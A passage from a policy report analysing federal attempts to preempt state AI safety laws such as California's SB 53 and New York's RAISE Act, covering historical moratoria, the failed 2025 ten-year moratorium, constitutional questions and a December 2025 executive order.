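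The industry side has since asked for less. In January 2026 a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked Congress for "a limited period" of preemption covering "certain" state laws while it developed a national framework. CCIA has kept opposing individual bills, including Connecticut's, and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto that one. But by December, Schruers said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim was a harmonized national approach. Two days before he spoke, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the House bill closest to the industry's goal was being rewritten to let stronger state laws survive. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted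 that it would be comprehensive.

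## Earlier federal moratoria on state rules for new technology

Supporters of a federal ban on state AI laws often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access. Congress has also limited state regulation of mobile phones, telecommunications networks, online speech and airlines, and it has kept a federal agency from writing passenger safety rules for commercial spaceflight. These laws show that Congress can shield a young industry from government rules. But most covered a narrow subject or left a federal regulator in charge, and none stopped states from regulating the safety of a whole technology.

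### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

As internet use grew in the mid-1990s, some state and local governments began to tax it and others considered doing so. Proposals included "bit taxes" based on how much people used the internet. A Senate report on the bill that became the Internet Tax Freedom Act warned of a patchwork of "unpredictable and overly burdensome" taxes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021).

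Congress responded with a temporary ban, which originally ran from 1 October 1998 to 21 October 2001. The South Carolina Department of Revenue's *Internet Access/Electronic Commerce Moratorium* (1998) reprints the original text. The ban barred state and local governments from taxing internet access, meaning the monthly fee a customer pays to get online, and from imposing "multiple" or "discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce. A multiple tax is one that a state imposes on an online sale that another state already taxes, without giving credit for the tax paid there. A discriminatory tax treats an online purchase worse than the same purchase offline. For example, a state that charges 6 percent sales tax on a book in a shop may charge 6 percent on the same book from the shop's website, but not 8 percent.

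The act let states keep any tax on internet access that they had "generally imposed and actually enforced" before 1 October 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2016 report *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*, thirteen states initially qualified.

Companies also had to meet conditions to benefit from the ban. Under the *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998), an internet provider lost its protection if it did not offer customers software for blocking material harmful to minors. A business also lost protection if it knowingly posted such material without checking visitors' ages or otherwise restricting access. The act did not restrict state regulation unrelated to taxes.

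Congress meant the ban to hold off new taxes while a 19-member commission studied the subject, according to *Internet Access Tax Moratorium*, a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). State and local governments had eight of the seats, as many as industry and consumer groups together. The commission needed a two-thirds majority to make a recommendation, and it reported in 2000 without reaching one on the main question, sales taxes.

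Congress nevertheless extended the temporary ban eight times, though not always promptly. The first extension came in November 2001, five weeks after the original ban expired. The ban lapsed again in November 2003 (Nellen, *Internet Tax Moratorium Update*, 2004), and Congress did not revive it until December 2004, when it did so retroactively. Most of the later extensions were provisions in spending bills, and one lasted only 11 days. In February 2016 Congress made the ban permanent as part of a trade enforcement law, which the Senate passed 75–20 (Schreiber, *Tax Adviser*). The law let states with older taxes on internet access keep them only until 30 June 2020.

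Even a ban on one kind of tax proved hard to define. Some states taxed high-speed connections over telephone lines as a telecommunications service, so in 2004 Congress rewrote the act to cover those connections and to let states tax internet phone calls. States and companies then disagreed over whether states could tax the network capacity that internet providers buy to serve their customers. GAO concluded in 2006 that they could, but in 2007 Congress expanded the ban to cover telecommunications that a provider buys to offer internet access.

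Courts have mostly read the act narrowly. In 2019 an Illinois appellate court let Chicago apply its 9 percent amusement tax to streamed films and music. Customers argued that the city taxed jukeboxes and pinball machines differently, but the court found that streaming at home was not similar enough to using a machine in a public place. In 2013, however, the Illinois Supreme Court used the act to strike down a law that made some online retailers collect tax because of how they advertised, while sparing retailers with similar arrangements in print and broadcasting. Both courts had to decide what the offline equivalent of a new service was.

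### What the tax ban achieved and what it cost

In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, used the act as a model for AI policy. He told a hearing that Congress had enacted a "ten-year internet tax moratorium" in 1998 and that the results were "extraordinary," according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*. The original ban was for three years, and the studies found little effect.

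Because of the exemption for older taxes, some states taxed internet access while the rest could not. Bruce, Deskins and Fox (2004) used this difference in *Has Internet Access Taxation Affected Internet Use?*. They compared all the states in 1998, 2000 and 2001 and found no evidence that the taxes affected how many people were online. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2006) used a 2005 survey of about 1,500 households to study broadband. Taxes on internet access had no statistically significant effect on where companies built networks. The effect on whether households subscribed was significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent level, and GAO could not tell whether the tax or other differences between the states caused it.

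These results cover only modest taxes on a monthly bill, and nobody can observe how heavily states would have taxed the internet without the ban. The studies also did not test the ban on discriminatory taxes, which may have deterred more harmful taxes. But they do not support the claim that the ban caused the internet's growth. The act also did not exempt online shopping from sales tax, though people often assume it did. Many online sales escaped the tax because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Quill v. North Dakota* (1992) that a state could not make a retailer collect it unless the retailer had a physical presence there. The Court overruled *Quill* in 2018.

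The cost to states is also uncertain. In 2003 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that ending the exemption for older taxes would cost state and local governments $160 million to more than $200 million a year by 2008. For the states that had such taxes in 1998, the loss was about 0.1 percent of tax revenue. *Congress Should End*, a 2014 paper from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities that opposed the ban, estimated the cost at $6.5 billion a year, assuming that every state and locality would apply its sales tax to internet access. The Congressional Research Service thought this unlikely, because several of the exempt states had dropped their taxes voluntarily and California had passed its own moratorium in 1999.

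Six states still taxed internet access when the exemption ended in 2020. The Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, wrote that they would have collected nearly $1 billion in fiscal year 2021 had it continued. Bloomberg Tax's *$1 Billion in Taxes on Internet Access Set to Vanish in July* (2020) attributed about half of that to Texas.

### Other federal limits on state regulation

*Mobile phones.* In 1993 Congress barred states from regulating mobile phone companies' rates or market entry. States kept control over "other terms and conditions" of service, such as billing and other consumer protections. A state could also ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to regulate rates if competition was failing to protect customers. California, New York and several other states asked, and the FCC refused them in 1995. Mobile companies remained subject to the FCC and to a federal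 requirement that their charges be just and reasonable.

A similar law for AI might bar states from deciding who may develop a model. SB 53 would survive because developers don't need California's permission to train or release a model. New York's registration rule would be more vulnerable because registering is a condition of operating there.

*Telecommunications networks.* Section 253 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 overrides any state or local requirement that prohibits a company from offering telecommunications service, or has that effect. Congress wanted to end the local telephone monopolies that many states had protected. The act replaced those protections with detailed federal rules that required the old monopolies to connect with new competitors and lease them parts of their networks.

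Section 253 also has a savings clause, which lets states keep competitively neutral rules that are necessary to protect public safety and welfare, consumers' rights or the quality of service. Under a similar clause, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably survive as safety laws. The best argument against them would be that their heavier duties fall only on the largest developers, which may not be competitively neutral.

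*Airlines.* The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is broader. Congress was ending federal control of fares and routes, and it added a preemption clause to keep states from regulating them instead. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court read the clause's phrase "related to" broadly enough to block state attorneys general from enforcing their guidelines on fare advertising. But Congress did not deregulate safety, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to regulate, and the Department of Transportation could still act against unfair and deceptive practices.

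An AI statute with equally broad wording would override nearly all of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court held that passengers could sue an airline for breaking its own contractual promises, but not under a state consumer fraud law. SB 53 likewise holds companies to commitments they wrote themselves, but *Wolens* would probably not save it because the state compels companies to make those commitments.

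*Online speech.* Section 230, added to the Communications Act in 1996, provides that a website or internet service is not treated as the publisher of what other people post on it. States may enforce laws consistent with this rule, but nobody can bring a claim under an inconsistent state law. Courts have read the protection broadly, so a person defamed on a social network can sue the author but generally not the network. Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it creates, and it leaves federal criminal law and intellectual property law in place. It has no end date, and no federal agency took over the job state courts had been doing.

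| | What states may not do | Existing state rules | Duration | Federal rules that remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline Deregulation Act (1978) | Enforce laws related to prices, routes or services | Overridden | Permanent | Safety rules; ban on unfair practices |
| Mobile phone law (1993) | Regulate rates or market entry | Overridden, but states could petition to keep rate rules | Permanent | FCC regulation |
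| Section 253 (1996) | Prohibit anyone from offering telecommunications service | Overridden, except neutral rules for safety, consumers and similar purposes | Permanent | FCC regulation and new competition rules |
| Section 230 (1996) | Hold online services liable for other people's content | Overridden where inconsistent | Permanent | No regulator; federal criminal law still applies |
| Internet Tax Freedom Act (1998) | Tax internet access; impose multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce | Older access taxes spared until 2020 | Three years, then extended and made permanent | No federal tax in place of the state ones |

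### The "learning period," from spaceflight to AI

In 2004 Congress restricted the FAA's power to make rules protecting the people on board commercial spacecraft. Few such flights had taken place, and Congress reasoned that regulators did not yet know which safety rules would work. The restriction, known as the learning period, was due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it repeatedly, most recently to 1 January 2028. One extension came in 2015, a year after a Virgin Galactic spacecraft broke up on a test flight, killing a pilot.

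Despite the restriction, the FAA may act against a design or practice that has seriously injured or killed someone on board a licensed flight, or that contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so. Companies must tell passengers in writing about the dangers and obtain their consent. The FAA also licenses every launch to protect people on the ground. The learning period does not bind the states, which may impose stricter requirements than the federal ones as long as they are consistent with federal law.

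Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, applied the same phrase to AI. On the institute's website in 2024, he proposed a moratorium, according to the R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. That June, he urged Congress's Joint Economic Committee to adopt a "learning period moratorium" on burdensome new AI rules (Thierer, 2024). He repeated the case to a House working group in April 2025 in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025), a month before a House committee advanced the ten-year ban.

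Thierer argued in House testimony that strict European rules and a "Sacramento Effect" of excessive state and local mandates would together constrain American developers. He said a pause would give them room to build a national market and keep the country ahead of China. He denied that a pause would leave AI without law. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, he wrote that states could still pass new technology-neutral rules, meaning rules that did not single out AI.

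The argument is plausible for a technology whose harms are small or fall on people who can choose to accept them. Early rules can be wrong, and a legislature may be slow to repeal them. But the spaceflight law postponed rules protecting passengers, who had agreed to the danger, while the FAA kept protecting bystanders. The catastrophic risks covered by SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall mostly on bystanders, who have not agreed to them. Technology-neutral law would also do little of what these two acts do. Negligence law can compensate a victim after an accident, but it does not require a developer to publish a safety plan or report a dangerous incident that injured nobody.

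A learning period also needs a way to gather information. The tax act set up a commission, and the spaceflight law let regulators respond to accidents. SB 53 and the RAISE Act produce the kind of information Congress would need to write a national rule, including incident reports and summaries of companies' risk assessments. A moratorium that blocked them would leave Congress with less of this information at the end of the period, unless it imposed a federal reporting duty.

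### How well the precedents fit AI

Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's AI Moratorium* argued that AI is plainly interstate commerce and that Congress should preempt its regulation as it did internet taxes. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, rejected the comparison because the tax act covered one well-defined activity, with explicit guidelines and an end date.

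The difference in scope is the strongest objection to the analogy. Congress barred a few kinds of tax and left states free to regulate the internet in other ways. California passed the first state law requiring companies to disclose data breaches in 2002, while the tax ban was in force, and every other state eventually passed its own version as the internet economy grew. The tax patchwork was also potentially much larger than the one frontier developers face. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of 7,600 to 14,500 state and local tax jurisdictions, while three states have comprehensive frontier AI laws.

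The 1998 tax act also exempted existing state taxes, whereas the ten-year ban in the 2025 House bill would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws they had already passed. If Congress instead exempted laws already in force, a moratorium starting in December 2026 would leave SB 53 alone but block the RAISE Act, which takes effect the next month. The exact wording would matter, because the 1998 exemption required a tax to be "actually enforced," and California has not yet brought a case under SB 53.

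Congress kept extending both the internet tax ban and the spaceflight learning period past their original end dates. The tax ban is now permanent, even though its original purpose was to allow time for a study. An end date is supposed to make Congress reconsider a ban. Given this history, an end date in an AI moratorium would protect state laws less than it appears to, even if the ban were set for three years rather than ten.

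The analogy is stronger on whether Congress replaced the state rules it blocked. The 1998 law put no federal tax in place of the state ones and even declared that Congress should not enact any, so Congress does not always substitute its own rule. The consequences differ, though, because a state that cannot tax internet access can tax something else, while a state that cannot regulate frontier models has few other ways to reduce the danger. In IAPP's *How Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium Cuts Into US State Level Powers*, Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, made a related distinction between harmonizing the rules and giving companies a ten-year "free pass."

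The tax act is also a less secure constitutional precedent than its long life suggests. Its ban directly commands the states, which resembles what the Supreme Court rejected in *Murphy v. NCAA*. The Congressional Research Service reports that legal scholars disagree about whether *Murphy* threatens the act, and few cases have tested the question. States would have more reason to challenge an AI moratorium on this ground.

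Section 230 is the closest precedent for a ban on state safety rules with no federal rule in their place. It permanently removed state-law protection against some real harms, and no federal regulator stepped in. However, Congress passed it together with new criminal penalties for sending indecent material to minors. The Supreme Court struck down most of those penalties in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), but the immunity survived. Section 230 also covers only other people's content, not a developer's handling of its own models. A ban on state frontier safety laws without a federal substitute would go further than any of these precedents.

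## The ten-year moratorium of 2025 and its defeat in the Senate

The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws on 22 May 2025, inside a budget bill of more than a thousand pages. Over the next six weeks, senators turned the moratorium into a condition on broadband grants, negotiated a cut to five years, and then struck it by 99 votes to 1. The House and Senate versions would have affected SB 53 and the RAISE Act differently.

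### The House clause

The ban on state laws was subsection (c) of section 43201 of H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which carried most of President Trump's tax and spending program. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. The text just before the ban in section 43201 gave the Commerce Department $500 million to replace old federal computer systems with commercial AI.

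The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a first version of the moratorium on 13 May. IAPP reported that, before the floor vote, the House limited the clause to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and added an exemption for state laws that carry criminal penalties. The House then passed the bill 215 to 214.

AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces the text that the House passed. It provided that for ten years from enactment, no state or locality "may enforce" any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The definition of automated decision systems was broad enough to include conventional credit scoring, since it covered any process derived from AI, statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or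 replace a human decision.

There were two exceptions. One spared any provision to the extent that violating it carries a criminal penalty. The other spared a law that met three conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as licensing in a way that helps people adopt it.
- It could not impose any substantive requirement on AI, such as a rule on design, performance, documentation or civil liability, unless the requirement came from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way.
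- Any fee had to be reasonable, based on cost, and the same for AI and comparable non-AI systems.

The drafters joined these conditions with "and," so a law had to meet all of them to qualify for the exception. Read literally, the exception protected almost no generally applicable laws. For example, a state might require employers to check every hiring test for bias, whether a person or a program grades it. This rule treats AI and non-AI tests alike, but it fails the first condition because its purpose is not to speed the adoption of AI. The state would instead have had to argue that the rule does not "regulate" AI at all and so lies outside the ban, and a court might well have agreed.

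The ban reached far beyond frontier models. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed laws she thought states could no longer enforce. She opposed the ban, so her list leans toward the broadest reading. It included provisions in 17 states' privacy laws that let people opt out of automated profiling, civil penalties for political deepfakes, and state rules on how agencies buy and use AI. Cantwell thought the ban might also block Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice against imitation and became important a few weeks later.

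### What the House text would have done to the two laws

In June 2025, SB 53 was still a bill consisting mainly of whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, added the transparency duties on 9 July, after the federal ban had failed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it. The version the legislature passed was stricter than the present one. It prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

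The clause barred states from enforcing laws but not from passing them, so Newsom could still have signed SB 53 in September and Hochul the RAISE Act in December. But if the clause had become law with the rest of the budget bill on 4 July 2025, neither state could have enforced its act until July 2035. Cantwell thought states would be unlikely to pass AI laws they could not enforce. A legislature might have done so anyway to have rules ready when the ban ended, though a compute threshold chosen in 2025 would probably have needed rewriting by then.

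The ban limited when a state could enforce a law but didn't change which conduct the law covered. After it expired, California could in principle have sued in August 2035 over an incident report that a company failed to file that June. Time limits on suits for penalties would have protected companies from most claims about earlier years.

Hardly any duty in SB 53 or the RAISE Act would have escaped the moratorium as generally applicable law. Both acts apply only to developers of AI models, not to makers of comparable non-AI systems. The moratorium named documentation requirements, which include the safety frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting would have fallen under its catch-all phrase "or other requirement." New York's ban on releasing dangerous models was plainly a restriction on AI. A state could have argued that these laws regulate companies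 and not models, but that argument is weak because the duties begin when a company trains a certain kind of model and mostly concern that model.

SB 53's whistleblower section had a better chance of surviving the moratorium. It governs employment contracts and retaliation, so a court might have found that it does not regulate AI models or systems and therefore falls outside the ban. It could not have relied on the exception for generally applicable laws, because it protects only employees of frontier developers. If the court had ruled otherwise, employees could still have relied on the state's ordinary whistleblower law. SB 53's computing cluster provision would probably have survived because it regulates nobody, as would its ban on city and county regulation of frontier AI, because it removes legal obstacles to AI.

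The duty not to make misleading statements about catastrophic risk is also specific to AI and would have been unenforceable. If a company lied to the public about its safety practices, however, the state could have tried to sue under its general consumer protection law. California probably could not have used its Unfair Competition Law to sue over a breach of SB 53 itself, because that would have been enforcing SB 53.

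The House text's exception for criminal laws would have given states a way around the moratorium. SB 53 and the RAISE Act carry no criminal penalties, but a legislature could have made it a misdemeanor to withhold a safety framework, and prosecutors could have enforced that provision. Supporters wanted the moratorium as relief from regulation, but it would have encouraged states to replace fines with prosecutions.

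### How the ban became a condition on broadband money

In the Senate, the House text was subject to the Byrd Rule, which bars provisions from a reconciliation bill if they do not affect the budget or affect it only incidentally to a policy goal. A ban on state laws spends no federal money, so it was unlikely to pass this test. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) explains that any senator can object to such a provision. The presiding officer then rules on the advice of the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official. Overturning the ruling takes 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats.

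Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal funding. His committee's version of 5 June added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states $42.45 billion in grants to build internet networks. Roll Call (2025) reported that states would have to pause their AI regulations to be eligible for the new money, and that Republican opposition was already forming around Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri.

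On 21 June the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision satisfied the Byrd Rule (Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025)). The approved text called the ban a "temporary pause" instead of a moratorium (Axios, 2025) and, according to the Center for American Progress, tied access to BEAD money more closely to the pause. Within days she reopened her review and asked for a rewrite because senators disagreed about how much money the condition put at risk (Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025)). Cruz said it was only the new $500 million, while Cantwell said it was the whole $42.45 billion. On 27 June the parliamentarian allowed the provision on condition that it applied only to the $500 million and clearly excluded the rest (Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025)).

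Cantwell had a good argument about the text. Two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, examined it in June. *The AI Moratorium* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) raised the question of the older grants. A follow-up memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), concluded that a court would most likely read the provision to reach all $42.45 billion. The two lawyers considered their objections still relevant to the bill as it stood on the afternoon of 30 June, three days after the parliamentarian had supposedly settled the matter.

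The memo also objected that private companies could have enforced the pause. The text provided that a state taking the money may not enforce its AI laws, and it did not make losing the grant the only consequence. Courts have let companies sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. An AI developer could have asked a federal court to declare a state law unenforceable, or raised the pause as a defense when the state sued. Arnold and Bullock argued that this broke the Byrd Rule, because a right for outside companies is not a necessary condition of a grant to a state. It also meant that a state that took the money and then enforced an AI law might have faced more than the loss of the grant.

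The Senate version would have left SB 53 and the RAISE Act in force if California and New York had turned down the new money. With $25 million set aside for other purposes, an even split of the $500 million would have given each state less than $10 million, which would not have been much reason for either to give up a frontier AI law. The threat depended on the older broadband grants, which were many times larger, so the two sides fought hard over the wording. Whether Congress may lawfully attach such a condition to grants it has already promised is a separate question.

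### The five-year compromise

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most outspoken Republican opponent, largely because of her state's protections for musicians and children. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a weaker version, amendment 2602 (Congressional Record, 2025). It cut the moratorium to five years and applied it only to states that received some of the new $500 million.

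The amendment also fixed the exception for generally applicable laws. Its drafters replaced the House's "and" with "or," so these laws no longer also had to promote AI to qualify. They listed as examples common law and laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. They dropped the House's separate exception for criminal penalties.

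The amendment spared general laws only where they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden." Suppose a singer sued an AI music company in Tennessee for imitating her voice. The company could have argued that checking every song its model produces against every protected voice is an undue burden, and that the state law is therefore unenforceable against it, a defense it would not have had under Tennessee law alone. A judge would then have had to decide whether the burden was undue.

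The amendment would not have protected SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because they are not general laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported on 30 June that Cantwell still thought the amendment could put all $42.45 billion in broadband funding at risk, which Cruz denied. The amendment would have let the Commerce Department cancel "grant funds awarded" to a state that took new money and then broke the pause, and that phrase was not limited to the new money. On that reading, a state with $1 billion in earlier grants that accepted another $10 million could have lost all of it for enforcing one AI law. A state that took none of the new money would not have faced this penalty.

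| | House text | Senate Commerce text | Cruz–Blackburn amendment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Passed 22 May 2025 | Released 5 June, revised later in June | Withdrawn 1 July |
| Length of the ban | Ten years | Ten years | Five years |
| States bound | All | Those taking BEAD money; after the ruling of 27 June, only the new $500 million | Those taking the new $500 million |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Unenforceable until July 2035 | Enforceable if the state declined the money | Enforceable if the state declined the money; otherwise not until July 2030 |

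The deal lasted about a day. Axios (2025) reported that advocacy groups attacked the qualification as a loophole that would make Tennessee lose its protections for children and artists. Blackburn withdrew, and Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) quoted her calling the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." She returned to her earlier plan to remove the ban altogether, now with Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat.

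### The vote of 1 July

Cruz withdrew the compromise at about four in the morning, during an all-night session of votes on amendments. He told the Senate that President Trump had called it a terrific agreement and that it "would have passed easily" if the other side had kept to it. He blamed its failure on outside interests, including China, Newsom and a teachers' union leader. PBS News noted that he did not mention the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed the ban.

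He then proposed that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment, which struck the whole section, by voice vote, since many of his colleagues would rather not vote on it. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1, a result the Senate Press Gallery (2025) logged at 4:24 a.m. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against striking the ban. He also voted against the budget bill that day. According to Inside Privacy, the bill passed the Senate 51 to 50 with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, the House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July, and Trump signed it, without the ban, the next day.

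The coalition against the ban was unusually broad. The 260 state legislators who had written to Congress came almost equally from the two parties. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reported that a majority of Republican governors signed a letter led by Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary. Parents who had lost children also appealed to the Senate. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) listed Microsoft, Meta, and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks as supporters of the ban.

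Republicans had practical reasons to break with the White House. Axios (2025) reported that some valued their own states' AI laws and others feared for their broadband grants. The Texas Tribune (2025) noted, for example, that Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a sweeping AI law that would probably have cost Texas, Cruz's own state, its share of the $500 million.

The 99 senators who voted to strike the moratorium did not all oppose preemption. By the time they voted, the only alternative was the older ten-year text, which its own author had stopped defending. Cruz voted to strike it, as did Mike Rounds of South Dakota, whom Privacy Daily described as a proponent of the moratorium. Blackburn also left room for preemption, saying that Congress could not block the states until it passed preemptive laws of its own (Hendrix 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget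 Vote*). Cantwell welcomed the result as a chance to write a new federal framework (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*).

The vote doesn't show that a majority wanted preemption either. Nobody tested Cruz's claim that the compromise would have passed easily. An amendment to strike the ban needed only four Republicans to join the 47 members of the Democratic caucus, and Blackburn and Hawley would have been two of them. The number of senators against any moratorium without a federal rule was therefore between about 50 and 99. Cruz could not save the ban without Blackburn, even though the president supported the compromise and the parliamentarian had cleared a version of the ban.

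### May Congress forbid states to regulate without regulating anyone itself?

Some opponents argued that the House ban would have been unconstitutional because it resembled the orders to states that the Supreme Court rejected in *Murphy v. NCAA*. The clause restricted states and imposed no duty on any AI company. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that if *Murphy* casts doubt even on the Internet Tax Freedom Act, it must cast much more doubt on a ban covering a vast and ill-defined area of state power.

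Jared Riggs, then a student at Yale Law School, gave the fullest reply in *Moratoria After Murphy*. Riggs thought preempting state AI laws without a federal standard would be a bad idea, but that Congress had the power to do it.

On his account, a preemption clause's validity depends less on its wording than on whether the statute, fairly read, gives private parties a right or places a restriction on them. Many valid clauses are phrased as commands to states. The Airline Deregulation Act, for example, provides that a state may not "enact or enforce" certain laws, and the Court in *Murphy* expressly approved it. That act gives airlines a right to set prices and routes free of state interference, and a court could likewise read the AI ban as giving developers a right not to be subject to state AI laws.

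The lack of any federal rule for AI companies raises a harder question. *Murphy* describes every form of preemption as resting on a federal law that "regulates the conduct of private actors, not the States." Opponents took this to mean that Congress must put some rules on companies before it can remove the states' rules. Riggs answered that granting a right is enough. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts without setting up a regulator, and states could not override it. The Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause because the accompanying federal rules were too limited.

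He also offered a thought experiment in which Congress sets federal rules for drug labels and bars states from adding their own, which is ordinary preemption. If Congress later repeals the federal rules but keeps the bar on state rules, the states are under the same restriction as before, so it is hard to see how the repeal could turn that restriction into an unlawful command. His last argument came from the dormant commerce clause, under which courts strike down state laws that burden interstate trade too heavily, even where Congress has not legislated. If a court can remove a state law and leave no federal rule in its place, Congress should be able to do so by statute.

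This reply is persuasive for laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and the facts of *Murphy* support it. The federal gambling law gave private parties no new freedom, because it made states keep their own prohibitions on sports betting. The AI moratorium would have freed companies from state restrictions, as preemption normally does. The reply is also stronger because the moratorium barred only enforcement, so legislatures would have remained free to pass whatever laws they liked.

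When the Court approved the airline act, it described the airlines' right as subject to federal constraints, and airlines do answer to federal safety and consumer regulators. A right to be free of state law without comparable federal rules would be new, at least for a whole technology, and the present Court might not accept it.

The House clause also reached laws that regulate no private party. Maryland, for example, requires its own agencies to assess the impact of high-risk AI systems. Forbidding Maryland to enforce that rule against its agencies would interfere with how a state runs its government, and would be hard to describe as giving companies a right. The argument from *Murphy* would be strongest here. But a court could strike down this part of the ban and leave the rest, so such a ruling would not help California and New York defend laws that bind private developers.

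Congress could avoid most of the difficulty by drafting more carefully. Riggs suggested a clause making everyone immune from civil liability under state AI laws passed after a certain date, which would explicitly create a private right without ordering the states to do anything. The Senate versions avoided the problem by offering states money in exchange for the pause.

### The defense bill

Supporters of the ban tried again that autumn. On 16 September Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (H.R. 5388; U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which combined a temporary moratorium on certain state AI laws with a requirement for a federal action plan. It went to the House Science Committee. House Republican leaders preferred a bill that was certain to pass. By 17 November they were considering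 adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025).

Trump backed the effort the next day on Truth Social. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, quotes his demand that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes. The House clause of May, by contrast, had contained no federal standard.

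The Byrd Rule does not apply to the defense bill, so supporters no longer had to present the ban as a condition on a grant. But the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so it would have needed at least seven Democrats even if all 53 Republicans had agreed. Democrats had voted unanimously that summer against a ban with no federal rules, and state officials of both parties still objected.

In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill was not the right place for preemption. Negotiators released the final text without it on 7 December, and Trump signed the executive order on state AI laws four days later.

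## The executive order of December 2025

After Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directs the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers "onerous." It also directs other federal agencies to consider withholding grants from those states and writing federal rules. The order did not override any state law, and SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later.

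### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the officials who work under him. It can assign them tasks and deadlines but gives them no new powers. Section 9 of the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reflects this limit by requiring officials to act "consistent with applicable law" and within the money Congress has provided.

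Section 9 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order against the federal government, so an AI company cannot sue an official for missing a deadline. A later president can revoke the order without Congress, as Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's order on AI.

ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explained that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts. A large developer that relied on the order and stopped publishing its safety framework would risk civil penalties in California. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wrote in December 2025 that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws."

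*Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes Trump as saying at the signing ceremony that he wanted "a central source of approval" for AI developers. The order does not create one, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to get a model approved before release.

### What each section requires

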